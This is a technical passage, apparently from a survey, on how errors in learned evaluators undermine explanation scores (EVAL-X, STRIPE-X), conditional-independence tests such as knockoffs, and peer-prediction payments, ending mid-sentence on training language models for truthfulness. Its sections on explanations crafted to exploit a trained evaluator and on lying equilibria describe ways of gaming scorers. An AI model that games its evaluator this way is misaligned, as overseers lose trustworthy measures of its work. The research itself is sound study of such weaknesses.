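Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that a trained evaluator may not reach the optimum. As a check, they trained a separate model for each subset of features, treated those models as ground truth, and found that EVAL-X gave similar results. This is the right comparison, but the number of models doubles with each added input, so the check is practical only when there are few inputs or few subsets to check.

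In their experiments, Puli and colleagues reduce the work by training the evaluator only on the subsets that the explanation method can produce. They draw the subset for each training case at random, so the mask still carries no information about the label. In the XOR example the explanation method can produce only two masks, so the validation loss would be the full 1.61 nats, however many other inputs there are. This approach requires a new evaluator for each explanation method, or at least for each set of masks.

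The same idea gives a simple test for a trained evaluator, which is to shuffle the explanation method's masks among the test cases and recompute the score. A shuffled mask has no connection to its case, so the shuffled explanation is non-encoding, and an exact evaluator would give it at least −H(y), the score of a forecaster with no inputs. In the softened XOR example, the shuffled score is 0.5 ln 0.99 + 0.5 ln 0.01 = −2.31, far below −H(y) = −0.69, which proves that the evaluator is wrong on these masks. The test can miss smaller errors. It can also miss errors confined to a few values of the visible inputs, which an explanation method could exploit.

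Held-out data also fail to reveal an error when they contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) gives an example from automated interpretability, where a language model writes short descriptions of the features inside a neural network and researchers score the descriptions. A small model learned to predict from a description which words in a text snippet activate the feature. It scored 0.526 on features held out from training. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 per cent as much, because the activating word tends to sit at a predictable place in the stored snippets. The held-out score was therefore weak evidence that the model used the descriptions. On ordinary text, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

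### Error in the encoding penalty

STRIPE-X subtracts α times the ENCODE-METER from the EVAL-X score, so its users must estimate the ENCODE-METER too. Puli and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the explanation method would choose a given subset, once from the visible values and the label, and once from the visible values alone. The estimate is the average KL divergence between the two predictions. If the label makes no difference to the prediction, the estimate is zero.

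The true KL divergence for a non-encoding explanation is zero. Because a KL divergence cannot be negative, any error in estimating it is an overestimate, which adds an unwarranted penalty multiplied by α.

Take a non-encoding explanation with an EVAL-X score of −0.497, the score that Llama 3's explanations received on the film reviews. It is 0.196 nats above the threshold of −0.693, below which STRIPE-X indicates encoding. At α = 20, an estimated ENCODE-METER of 0.01 nats produces a penalty of 0.2, and the explanation fails with −0.697. The tolerance is 0.196/α:

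| α | Smallest ENCODE-METER error that fails the explanation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.010 |
| 42 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.0005 |

As the previous section showed, α must be above 42 to correctly rank an explanation that encodes on a tenth of cases, and above 400 for one that encodes on a hundredth. The tolerance for error at those settings is very small, and it is even smaller for explanations that predict the label less well. At α = 20, the non-encoding explanation that always shows the lower animal, with an EVAL-X score of −0.61, would fail at an error of 0.004.

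Puli and colleagues describe the choice of α as a trade-off. A large α gives bad scores to non-encoding explanations whose ENCODE-METER is misestimated, and a small α lets some encoding explanations score well. For explanations with an EVAL-X score of −0.497, the right-hand column of the table is also the smallest true ENCODE-METER value that the threshold test can detect. Changing α moves the line between passing and failing, but only a better estimate can help separate a true value of 0.01 from an error of 0.01.

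This danger was small in the published results. Llama 3's explanations had an estimated ENCODE-METER of 0.114, more than eleven times the value needed to fail, so a false alarm would require a very large overestimate. On the dog and cat images, the optimal explanation's penalty of 0.04 corresponds to an error of only 0.002. But these tasks were small and had few possible selections. On the film reviews, the classifier had to distinguish five common selections. With thousands, it would have far less data for each.

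The penalty also partly protects against evaluator errors. In the XOR example, the visible noise reveals nothing about the label, but which noise input the method chose reveals it completely. The true ENCODE-METER value is therefore ln 2 = 0.69. If the classifier estimates this correctly, the noise explanation's STRIPE-X score at α = 20 is about −13.9, even though EVAL-X alone gives it a perfect score.

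This protection is fairly general. The ceiling described above applies to any evaluator, so an encoding explanation's estimated EVAL-X score never exceeds the true optimum. If evaluator error lowers the scores of non-encoding explanations by at most ε nats, an α larger than (I(y; x) + ε)/φ still ranks them above an encoding explanation whose ENCODE-METER value is φ. The threshold test is more fragile. In the softened XOR example, an explanation that always shows noise A is useless but non-encoding. Its true score is −0.69, but its estimated score is −2.31, so the test wrongly marks it as encoding.

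All of this depends on a good estimate of the ENCODE-METER. If the classifier fails to learn how the method's choices depend on the label, the estimated penalty is zero, and the noise explanation keeps its near-perfect score whatever the value of α. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because the procedure draws the labels for the penalty from the EVAL-X model instead of from the data.

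### Scores above the full input

An exact evaluator predicts the label at least as well from the full input as from any selection that a method makes without seeing the label. If a selection scores higher than the full input, either the evaluator is inexact or the method saw the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found such scores on medical data.

They compared ten explanation methods on three tasks: detecting a heart conduction fault from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images, and predicting from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would return within 30 days. Each method ranked the inputs by importance. They then gave an evaluator trained on random masks only the top-ranked percentage of inputs, for a series of percentages from 0 to 100, and recorded its average log score at each. The resulting curve should rise towards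 the full-input score and stay below it.

For many of the methods, the curve went above the full-input score on all three tasks. The cause could be misestimation or label leakage, which occurs when the explanation method itself uses the true label. Seven of the ten methods explain one chosen class at a time, and this test used the true class. Such a method can leave out the evidence against the true label. In an invented example from the paper, a patient has a 55 per cent chance of readmission based on the full discharge note, but omitting "denies" from "denies chest pain" makes the chance appear to be 80 per cent.

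Leakage can push a score above the full input's score even with an exact evaluator. The paper's proof uses a label that is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2, where x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1 and x₂ is always 0.5. If x₁ = 0.2, the full input gives the label 1 a probability of 0.35, and the average log score is −0.65. The method can leak the label by showing only x₂ when the label is 1 and only x₁ when it is 0. The exact probability of the actual label then rises from 0.35 to 0.5 when the label is 1 and stays at 0.65 when it is 0, so the average score improves to −0.52.

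To separate leakage from estimation error, Jethani and colleagues used two methods that do not use the label, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. Both rank inputs by how much they bring the prediction closer, in KL divergence, to the prediction from the full input. Without the label, they cannot beat the full input under an exact evaluator, so any excess must come from estimation error. Their curves mostly stayed below the full-input line, but FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the discharge notes rose slightly above it. The size of the rise roughly indicates the size of the error. The methods that used the true label rose further, and Jethani and colleagues concluded that leakage was the main cause of their excess.

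That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The effect of error depends on which inputs an explanation selects, and different methods select different inputs. An evaluator could be nearly right on the masks that SHAP-KL chooses and badly wrong on those that another method chooses. According to the paper, it is hard to tell leakage from better estimation on small subsets without prior knowledge of how the inputs relate to the label.

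For methods that don't see the label, the excess of a selection's score over the measured full-input score is a lower bound on the evaluator's average KL divergence error on the full input, apart from sampling noise in the test set. This follows because the proof in the paper holds for any predictor, exact or not, so no selection can score above what an exact evaluator would score on the full input. The excess doesn't measure the error on small masks, and its absence proves very little. In the softened XOR example, the evaluator is badly wrong but there is no excess, because it scores 0 on the full input and −0.01 on the noise explanation.

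The paper also reports that the evaluator performed about as well on the full input as the original model did, measured by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The two models reached 0.951 and 0.947 on the retinal images, and 0.774 and 0.775 on the discharge notes. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so two models can have the same AUROC even if one outputs much worse probabilities.

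An evaluator trained on the original mix of retinal images will tend to give too much probability to "normal" on the test set, because 73.5 per cent of the images in the full collection were normal, while the test set contained equal numbers of all five disease grades. The scores are consistent with this. In a second comparison, in which the class-based methods explained the predicted class instead of the true one, five of the ten methods had an average score below −1.61 over all subset sizes. A forecaster who ignored the images and gave each grade a probability of 0.2 would have scored −1.61. Part of the excess on these images may therefore come from the change in the mix of cases rather than from difficulty with masks.

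### Optimising against EVAL-X on film reviews

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately tried to get high EVAL-X scores for explanations that encode, whereas in the earlier cases error helped explanations that nobody had designed to exploit a trained evaluator. They used film reviews labelled positive or negative, on which their prediction model was 92.5 per cent accurate. They scored explanations by the evaluator's accuracy and AUROC, and treated a drop of more than 10 per cent from the original model as a sign that the evaluator had detected encoding.

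Their simpler method takes the predicted label and shows the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. It ignores everything else about how the model reached its prediction. The evaluator's accuracy on these words, averaged over five training runs, was as follows:

| Words shown | Evaluator's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
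| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

With ten words or more the explanations passed the test, and with 100 they matched the full model almost exactly.

Their other method queries the evaluator with one word of the review at a time and shows any word for which the evaluator outputs the predicted label. With direct access to the evaluator, a single word chosen this way would give the same accuracy as the full model. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator from different random starting points and chose words by majority vote. Accuracy was 80.0 per cent with ten words, which fails the test. It was 83.0 per cent with 50 words and 91.0 per cent with 100, which both pass.

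Puli and colleagues reply that such results do not require any misestimation. When explanations are limited in length, the encoding explanation in their three-bit example beats the non-encoding ones even with exact probabilities. They also show that accuracy and AUROC are worse measures than the log score and can fail even weak detection. In the same example, an exact evaluator that sees only the bit the encoding explanation selects predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, the same as with all three bits. The log score is lower with one bit (−0.44) than with all three (−0.33) because it also depends on the evaluator's confidence, which is only 70 per cent with one bit.

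The reply fits the first method well. Words typical of positive reviews are real evidence of a positive review, and an exact evaluator would also respond to them. The reply also explains much of the second method's success. A long review of either kind probably contains some word that shifts an exact evaluator slightly towards the predicted label. A probability of 0.51 counts as correct under accuracy, although its log score is only −0.67.

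But the experiment with copies suggests that estimation error also contributed. Exact evaluators would all be identical, so words chosen with one would work equally well on another. When Hsia and colleagues chose ten words using a single copy, however, accuracy on the other evaluators averaged 80.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. Much of what the search found was therefore specific to one training run.

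## Feature-importance tests with an estimated input distribution

The theorems about explanation scores cover only an exact evaluator. Statisticians have also proved what happens with an estimated one in a closely related problem, which is to decide whether one input, or feature, carries information about an outcome beyond what the other features carry. For example, a geneticist may want to know whether a genetic variant helps predict a disease once she knows the patient's other variants. If it doesn't, the variant and the disease are conditionally independent given the other variants. The ENCODE-METER measures departures from the same kind of independence, between the label and an explanation method's choice of inputs. Below, X is the feature being tested, Y is the outcome and Z is all the other features.

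### The conditional randomisation test

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, proposed a test that compares the real values of X with fake ones:

1. Choose a statistic that tends to be large when X matters, such as the correlation between X and Y, and compute it on the real data.
2. For each case, draw a fake value of X from the distribution of X given that case's Z, without looking at Y.
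3. Compute the statistic again with the fake column in place of the real one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times. The p-value is (1 + the number of fake columns that score at least as high as the real one) / (M + 1).

If three of 99 fake columns score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04, and a test at the 5 per cent level flags the feature.

The fake columns depend on Z exactly as X does, but they have no further connection with Y. If the real X has none either, it is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top five. The false-positive rate, here the chance of flagging a feature that adds nothing, is therefore at most 5 per cent for any sample size, statistic or relationship between Y and the features. A poor statistic only makes the test more likely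 to miss features that matter.

The proof requires the exact distribution in step 2, so the evaluator is the model that supplies it. Scientists sometimes know the distribution because they control it, as in genetic crossing experiments. More often they estimate it from unlabelled cases, which record X and Z but not Y. Genetics suits this approach because researchers have many genomes from people whose disease status they don't know.

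### Small errors add up over the test cases

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, use total variation distance to bound how much an estimated distribution can raise the test's false-positive rate. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0.02 for single tosses of a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 52 per cent of the time. For 1,000 tosses it is about 0.47, because the probability of more than 510 heads is about 25 per cent with the fair coin and about 73 per cent with the other.

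Their theorem says that a test at level α has a false-positive rate of at most

α + the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the whole column of X values, given Z.

If the real column came from the estimated distribution, the test would be exact. Switching to the true distribution changes the probability of any event, including a false positive, by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which proves the theorem. The theorem assumes that nobody used the test cases' X and Y values to choose the statistic or fit the estimate.

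Suppose there are 1,000 test cases, and the model of X given Z is correctly specified, with k = 10 parameters fitted on N = 100,000 unlabelled cases. In large samples, the expected KL divergence of such a model from the truth is about k/(2N), or 0.00005 nats per case. Summed over the 1,000 independent test cases, this is 0.05 nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, or 0.158. A 5 per cent test could therefore flag a useless feature up to about 21 per cent of the time. Bringing the bound on the excess under one percentage point takes about 25 million unlabelled cases.

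| Unlabelled cases | Total KL (nats) | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Rate with the most damaging statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 55% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 21% | 9.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 10% | 6.1% |
| 25,000,000 | 0.0002 | 6% | 5.2% |

The last column is lower because Pinsker's inequality is somewhat loose and because the theorem covers every significance level at once. Berrett and colleagues show that, with many fake columns, some statistic reaches the total variation distance at some significance level, though not necessarily 5 per cent. The column uses a normal approximation that is usually good when many cases each contribute a little to the discrepancy. By this calculation, about 1.2 million unlabelled cases keep the excess at the 5 per cent level under one percentage point.

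Adding test cases makes the bound worse. With 10,000 test cases and the same 100,000 unlabelled ones, the bound rises from 21 to 55 per cent, because a larger sample makes any difference between real and fake columns easier to detect, including differences caused by the model's error. If both samples grow in proportion, the bound never improves. Misspecification error also grows with the number of test cases. If the best version of a model still loses 0.0005 nats per case, the loss reaches 0.5 nats over 1,000 test cases, and more unlabelled data cannot reduce it.

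### What simulations find

Actual false-positive rates can be far below these bounds. Berrett and colleagues simulated 50 test cases with 20 other features, used correlation as the statistic, and fitted a correctly specified linear model on 50 to 500 unlabelled cases. The false-positive rate was very close to 5 per cent once there were more unlabelled cases than test cases. Even with 500 unlabelled cases, the bound calculated above is still about 76 per cent.

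The gap arises because correlation with Y is affected only by errors in the model of X that happen to correlate with Y. A worst-case statistic is affected by every error, and building one requires knowing where the model is wrong. Ordinary users don't choose statistics to exploit these errors, but training an explanation method to raise its evaluator's score does search for them, so the bound may be more realistic in that case.

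Using the wrong kind of model did more harm. When X had a curved relationship with the other features but the model assumed a straight line, the false-positive rate rose with the curvature. It rose less for Berrett and colleagues' variant, the conditional permutation test. This test makes each fake column by rearranging the real X values, and is more likely to use arrangements that are more probable under the model. The same upper bound applies to it, and it detected real effects only slightly less often.

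A test can also give too many false positives when the unlabelled cases come from a different population than the test cases. In *CRT\** (2026), Zhang, Chen and Leng ran five existing tests at the 5 per cent level under this condition and found false-positive rates between 6.7 and 22.9 per cent. Their own method, which adjusts the model to the test population, had a rate of 4.4 per cent, but it assumes that X depends linearly on a few of the other features.

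The other danger is fitting the model on the test cases themselves. For tests on groups of features, *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a false-positive rate of 17.8 per cent in one setting, even though the fitted normal model was correctly specified. The parameters were fitted to the real columns, and refitting the model to fake columns drawn from it may give different parameters, so the real and fake columns are no longer interchangeable. The error can also go the other way: when Berrett and colleagues reused the test data for a single feature, their tests flagged it somewhat too rarely in small samples.

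Lin and colleagues avoid estimating the parameters. For normal data, they generate random fake columns with exactly the same covariances, with one another and with the other features, as the real columns. Once these covariances are fixed, the distribution of the columns no longer depends on the unknown parameters, so the test is exact at any sample size for which the construction works. The model family must still be right, and Lin and colleagues prove another total variation bound for departures from it.

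### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

Testing many features one at a time is slow. When Candès and colleagues compared two methods on 600 features, the conditional randomisation test took roughly three years of serial computing time, while their faster method, model-X knockoffs, took about six hours. The slower test did find somewhat more of the relevant features.

The faster method creates a fake copy, called a knockoff, of every feature. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. An analyst then fits any model that predicts the outcome from both and computes, for each feature, W = importance of the feature − importance of its knockoff. If a feature adds nothing, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The analyst can therefore estimate how many of the large positive values are due to chance by counting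 the large negative ones.

The procedure selects all features with W at or above a threshold t, and chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If 40 features have W ≥ t and three have W ≤ −t, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, which is just low enough for q = 0.10. Candès and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that add nothing, is then at most q. In their analysis of Crohn's disease, with 377,749 genetic variants from 4,913 people, they made twice as many discoveries as the original study of the same data. They used an estimated input distribution, so the theorem's exact guarantee didn't apply.

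With an estimated distribution, the coin is no longer quite fair. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, measure the bias for each feature by an observed KL divergence:

KL = sum over cases of ln [P(x) Q(x′) / (Q(x) P(x′))],

where x is the real value, x′ its knockoff, P the true distribution of the feature given the others, and Q the estimate. If this quantity is at most ε for a feature that adds nothing, the odds that its W is positive are roughly e^ε to 1 at worst. This leads to the bound

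false discovery rate ≤ q × e^ε + the probability that KL exceeds ε for at least one useless feature,

for whichever ε makes the right-hand side smallest. Suppose q is 10 per cent and there is a 1 per cent chance that some useless feature exceeds ε = 0.2. The bound is then 12.2 + 1 = 13.2 per cent.

The bound cannot be improved much if it has to cover every selection procedure. Barber and colleagues show that if a feature's KL is almost always at least 0.2, some procedure whose false discovery rate would be exactly 10 per cent under the estimated distribution has a rate of about 11.8 per cent or more under the true one. Users cannot compute the KL, because it depends on the unknown P. For normally distributed features, it will be small if the number of unlabelled cases is much larger than n × s × (ln p)², where n is the number of test cases, p the number of features and s the largest number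 of features directly related to any one feature. With 1,000 cases, 1,000 features and s = 10, that product is about 480,000.

Simulations are again more favourable. With 800 cases and 1,500 features, Candès and colleagues used a covariance estimate that was off by nearly 50 per cent and got almost the same results as with the true covariances. Fitting the covariances too closely to the test data was also relatively safe, because the false discovery rate stayed below its 10 per cent target as the fit tightened. The method eventually found almost nothing, however, because in the extreme case each knockoff is identical to its feature and every W is zero.

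Barber and colleagues point to earlier examples in which knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances of heavy-tailed features (those with frequent extreme values) failed to control false discoveries. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which such knockoffs work in large samples. The procedure tolerates more error when the importance measure is more accurate, and heavier tails require stronger signals. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) extends the KL bound to a version of knockoffs that selects transformations of the features, such as pairwise comparisons. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), researchers are currently studying whether an accurate model of the outcome can make up for a wrong model of the features.

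### No valid test without assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that a test of conditional independence must make assumptions about the data's distribution to be useful. If a test's false-positive rate is at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then it detects any real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and flagging 5 per cent of features at random.

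The proof hides X in the digits of Z. Suppose that in one case Z is 0.5273 and X is 0.81. Change Z to 0.527300000081, and do the same in every other case. The new Z reveals X completely, so X adds nothing to it, and the two variables X and Y are now conditionally independent. But the data have hardly changed, so a test that flagged the original dependence more than 5 per cent of the time will also flag the new data more than 5 per cent of the time, which contradicts its guarantee. For any given test, one can place the extra digits far enough out for this to work. (The full proof also adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous.)

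The theorem requires only Z to be continuous, so it covers tests for encoding, where X indicates whether the method chose a certain subset, Y is the label and Z consists of the visible values. If the visible values are continuous, as laboratory measurements are, no test based on these three variables can both limit false accusations for every distribution and detect encoding better than chance. An assumption-free 95 per cent lower confidence limit for the ENCODE-METER can be above zero at most 5 per cent of the time, because checking whether it is above zero is itself a test for encoding.

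The obstacle disappears when the visible values are discrete and repeat often. In the three-bit example, a tester can check for dependence separately among the cases with *a* = 0 and those with *a* = 1. With continuous inputs, a model of the inputs can replace repetition. If the explanation method works from the inputs alone, the tester can keep the visible values, redraw the hidden ones from the model, and run the method again to get a fake choice of subset that has no connection with the label beyond the visible values. This is a conditional randomisation test for encoding, and the total variation bound applies to it.

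Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure relies on a different assumption. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z with two regressions, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and checks whether the products average to zero. The main condition is that the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so a very accurate regression can compensate for a weaker one. But the test detects only dependence that makes the average nonzero, and it would miss the encoding in the three-bit example. Learning that the method chose *a* raises the probability of label 1 when *a* = 1 and lowers it by the same amount when *a* = 0, so the products average to zero. Replacing the label with an indicator of whether it matches *a* would make the encoding detectable, but the tester must choose this recoding without looking at the test data.

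## Paying for honest reports with a learned prediction

Peer prediction collects reports from people who may not bother to be honest, such as restaurant customers or reviewers of scientific papers, when there is no answer key to check the reports against. It pays each person according to how well her report predicts another person's. The evaluator is whatever makes that prediction.

### Scoring one report by another

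In the mechanism of Miller and colleagues, two people judge the same item and each forms a private impression, or signal. Suppose Ann and Ben have eaten at the same restaurant, and each signal is 1 for good or 0 for bad. The mechanism is given the joint distribution of the two signals. Assuming Ann's report matches her signal, it computes how likely Ben is to report 1 or 0, then pays her the log score of that prediction once Ben has reported.

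Suppose Ben sees 1 with probability 0.7 if Ann saw 1, and with probability 0.4 if she saw 0. Ann saw 1 and expects Ben to be honest. Her average pay is

- for reporting 1: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611
- for reporting 0: 0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = −0.795

Honesty earns her 0.184 nats more. Had she seen 0, honesty would have earned −0.673 and a lie −0.865, a difference of 0.192. (A fixed fee can make the pay positive without changing the comparison.)

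To prove this in general, let q(y | x) be the true probability that Ben reports *y* when Ann's signal is *x*. Ann's report determines only which forecast the mechanism scores, and an honest report selects q(· | x), the true distribution of Ben's report. Because the log score is strictly proper, this forecast has the highest expected score, and reporting x′ instead lowers her expected score by KL(q(· | x) ‖ q(· | x′)). This loss is positive whenever the two signals lead to different predictions, a condition called stochastic relevance.

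This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, but not the only one. If Ben always reports 1 without tasting the food, Ann does best to do the same, and both earn ln 0.7 = −0.357, more than the −0.637 an honest pair averages. According to *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018), every mechanism that asks only for the answer to a single task has uninformative equilibria that pay more than honesty.

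### The honesty margin

The honesty margin is the smallest amount by which any lie lowers the expected score, which is 0.184 nats in the example. Suppose the evaluator overstates the 0.7 as 0.95. Ann's honest report then earns 0.7 ln 0.95 + 0.3 ln 0.05 = −0.935, and the lie still earns −0.795, so she should report 0. People who saw 0 should also report 0, so the reports carry no information. If this is the evaluator's only error, honesty remains best until the overstated probability reaches about 0.91.

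As when ranking two candidates by uncertain scores, honesty stays best if its lead over every lie is more than twice the largest error. Average pay is an average of log probabilities, so if the evaluator's ln p(y | x) is always within η of the true ln q(y | x), the condition is

2η < honesty margin.

In the example η must be below 0.092, which allows the evaluator to raise the 0.7 to about 0.726. The condition is cautious. With only two possible answers, honesty here survives any error up to about 0.36, the point at which the evaluator could make the same prediction, 0.571, after either report. (Such an evaluator can be calibrated and still give no reason to be honest.)

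The bound η has to hold for every possible answer, however rare, but a weaker guarantee requires the evaluator to be accurate only on average. No forecast of Ben's report scores higher on average than the true one, so a lie cannot earn more on average than an exact evaluator would pay for honesty. An honest report falls short of that amount by the KL divergence between q(· | x) and the evaluator's forecast. If this divergence is at most ε for every signal, no lie gains more than ε over honesty.

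This is approximate incentive compatibility, which means that honesty may not be the best strategy, but nobody can gain more than ε by lying. In the example, the divergence between 0.7 and 0.95 is 0.324 nats, and the reporter gains 0.140 by lying. The approximate guarantee doesn't require the evaluator to be accurate about reports that no honest person would make.

### Learning the payment from many similar tasks

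Designers seldom know the joint distribution, and no payment rule works for every distribution. The reason, according to *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), is that two people with different prior beliefs may see different things and still end up with identical beliefs about their peers. The same report is then best for both, so at least one of them has no strict incentive to be honest. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) lists a prior belief shared by all respondents as an assumption of peer prediction.

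One alternative is to learn the distribution from reports on many similar tasks. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, use some of the tasks for learning and the rest for payment. Let r(x, y) be the probability that Ann reports *x* and Ben reports *y* on the same task, divided by the probability of that pair if their reports were independent. In the restaurant example, r is 1.225 if both report 1, 1.4 if both report 0, and 0.7 if they disagree. In the version based on KL divergence, Ann's pay is

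1 + ln r(their reports on one task) − r(her report on a second task, his on a third).

Agreement on the shared task raises her pay, and the last term removes the advantage of always giving a popular answer. When reports are honest and r is exact, her average pay equals the mutual information between the two signals, which is 0.045 nats here.

Schoenebeck and Yu prove that no combination of reporting strategies and scoring function can pay more than this on average, even if the function is wrong. Errors in the learned function can therefore only lower the pay for honest reports. If they lower it by at most ε with probability 1 − δ over the learning tasks, then with the same probability, no strategy earns over ε more than honest reporting. Strategies that ignore the signal earn at most zero, so honest reporting earns more than they do when ε is below 0.045. This removes the original mechanism's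 problem of lazy agreement.

The number of learning tasks needed depends greatly on the method of calculation. A general theorem in the paper turns an error in the estimated distribution into a bound on ε. In the restaurant example, using this theorem to guarantee ε = 0.01 would take more than 100 billion learning tasks. A standard large-sample approximation puts the average loss at about 0.6/N nats for N tasks, so about 60 tasks would bring it down to 0.01. The estimates differ because the theorem has to cover the worst distribution and the worst direction of error, neither of which is involved in counting reports in a two-by-two table.

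This approach always leaves some error. Schoenebeck and Yu show that, for smooth versions of their payment, no formula based on a fixed number of tasks averages exactly to the mutual information for every distribution. This is because the mutual information is not a polynomial in the underlying probabilities, whereas the average of any such formula is.

A determinant is a polynomial, so a payment based on determinants avoids the problem. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use such a payment to reward language models for judging whether another model's answers are correct. They divide the tasks into two groups, count how often two judges give each pair of verdicts in each group, and multiply the determinants of the two tables of counts. This requires no learned evaluator, and under mild assumptions, honesty is a judge's best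 strategy whatever the other judges do, provided there are at least four tasks and the verdicts are yes-or-no.

The drawbacks are a noisy payment and a short list of permitted answers. With four tasks and the restaurant probabilities, the payment is nonzero only about 7 per cent of the time.

### When the training reports were dishonest

An evaluator that learns from reports learns what people report, which may differ from what they saw. Kamble and colleagues describe honesty in such systems as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because honesty is an equilibrium if the mechanism treats the reports as honest. Their mechanism pays Ann only when she agrees with a peer, and pays less for answers on which people often agree. It estimates how often people agree on each answer from the reports themselves, and honesty is an equilibrium once there are enough tasks.

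But dishonest reporting can also sustain itself. Suppose everyone reports 0 after a good meal and 1 after a bad one. The evaluator learns that a report of 0 predicts another 0 with probability 0.7, and that a report of 1 predicts a 0 with probability 0.4. Under the log-score payment, a newcomer who enjoyed her meal earns −0.795 on average if she honestly reports 1, and −0.611 if she follows the custom. Honesty lowers her average payment by 0.184, exactly as much as lying would if everyone else were honest.

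Schoenebeck and Yu show that no mechanism that sees only the reports can fix this, because honest people would produce the same reports in a world where good and bad were swapped. So their strongest guarantee is that honesty pays strictly more than every strategy except a consistent relabelling of the answers. This may not matter much for star ratings on a review site, where people already agree on what "good" means, but it matters more if software agents learn their reporting strategy from the payments alone.

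Dishonesty that loses information has a different effect. Suppose that in the past, people who had a bad meal reported 1 half the time, perhaps out of politeness. An evaluator trained on unlimited such data predicts that a peer will report 1 with probability 0.81 after a report of 1, and 0.70 after a report of 0. As long as the others stay polite, Ann does best to be honest. But if everyone becomes honest and nobody retrains the evaluator, someone who saw 1 gets −0.645 for reporting 1 and −0.611 for reporting 0. People who saw 0 still do best to report 0, so once again everyone does best to report 0.

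Schoenebeck and Yu avoid this mismatch by learning from the current batch of reports. Their guarantee also requires accurate learning only when people are honest. Even if people lie in a way that the learning algorithm handles badly, their average pay cannot exceed the mutual information between the true signals.

### Language models that predict one review from another

Counting works for star ratings but not for written reviews, because nearly every review is unique. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the evaluator instead. Given Ann's review, the model assigns a probability to each token (word fragment) of Ben's review in turn. Ann's score is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. A second version also gives the model a synopsis, such as the abstract of the paper under review, so that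 Ann earns little for repeating it.

Their theorem assumes that, for every honest review, the KL divergence between the model's distribution over the other review and the true one is at most ε. A lie then gains at most ε, for the reason given above. To reward effort as well, the payment per nat must be large enough to compensate the reviewer for reading the paper. In the restaurant example, effort adds only 0.045 nats to the average score, so an opinion that takes ten dollars' worth of effort requires about 220 dollars per nat. At that rate, if ε is 0.01 nats, a reviewer could gain up to 2.20 dollars by lying.

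Lu and colleagues call their assumption strong, and it is very strong for text because errors add up over tokens. If the model's forecasts diverged by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence for a 300-token summary would be 3 nats.

They tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, and on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. A language model first rewrote each review in a standard format to remove differences in style. In each trial they drew two reviews of the same item, degraded the first, and recorded the change in its score. Replacing it with a review of a different item, or deleting every other sentence or every other judgment, lowered the average score on both datasets.

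They also replaced human reviews of the papers with reviews by two OpenAI models of the time:

| Evaluator sees the abstract? | Replacement | Average drop (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| no | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| yes | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| yes | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

All four drops are statistically significant over 500 trials, and showing the abstract made GPT-4's reviews easier to tell apart from human ones. The score is still a weak guide for a single review. The changes roughly follow a bell curve, so the human review would outscore GPT-4's in only about 56 per cent of trials without the abstract and 64 per cent with it. Today's models may also write better reviews than GPT-4 did, in which case a lower score for them would no longer indicate that the method works.

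These tests show that worse reviews earn less on average, which is a minimum requirement for any useful payment. They don't measure ε, and nobody in them was trying to raise a score. Lu and colleagues leave deliberate manipulation for future work. The drop of 2.9 nats for GPT-4 is about the size of the hypothetical 3-nat error above, so an evaluator that separates good reviews from bad ones could still be too inaccurate for the theorem to guarantee much.

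### Training and testing language models by peer prediction

The people who report can also be language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question, and call them participants. Another model, the expert, serves as the evaluator. For each pair of participants, the first earns

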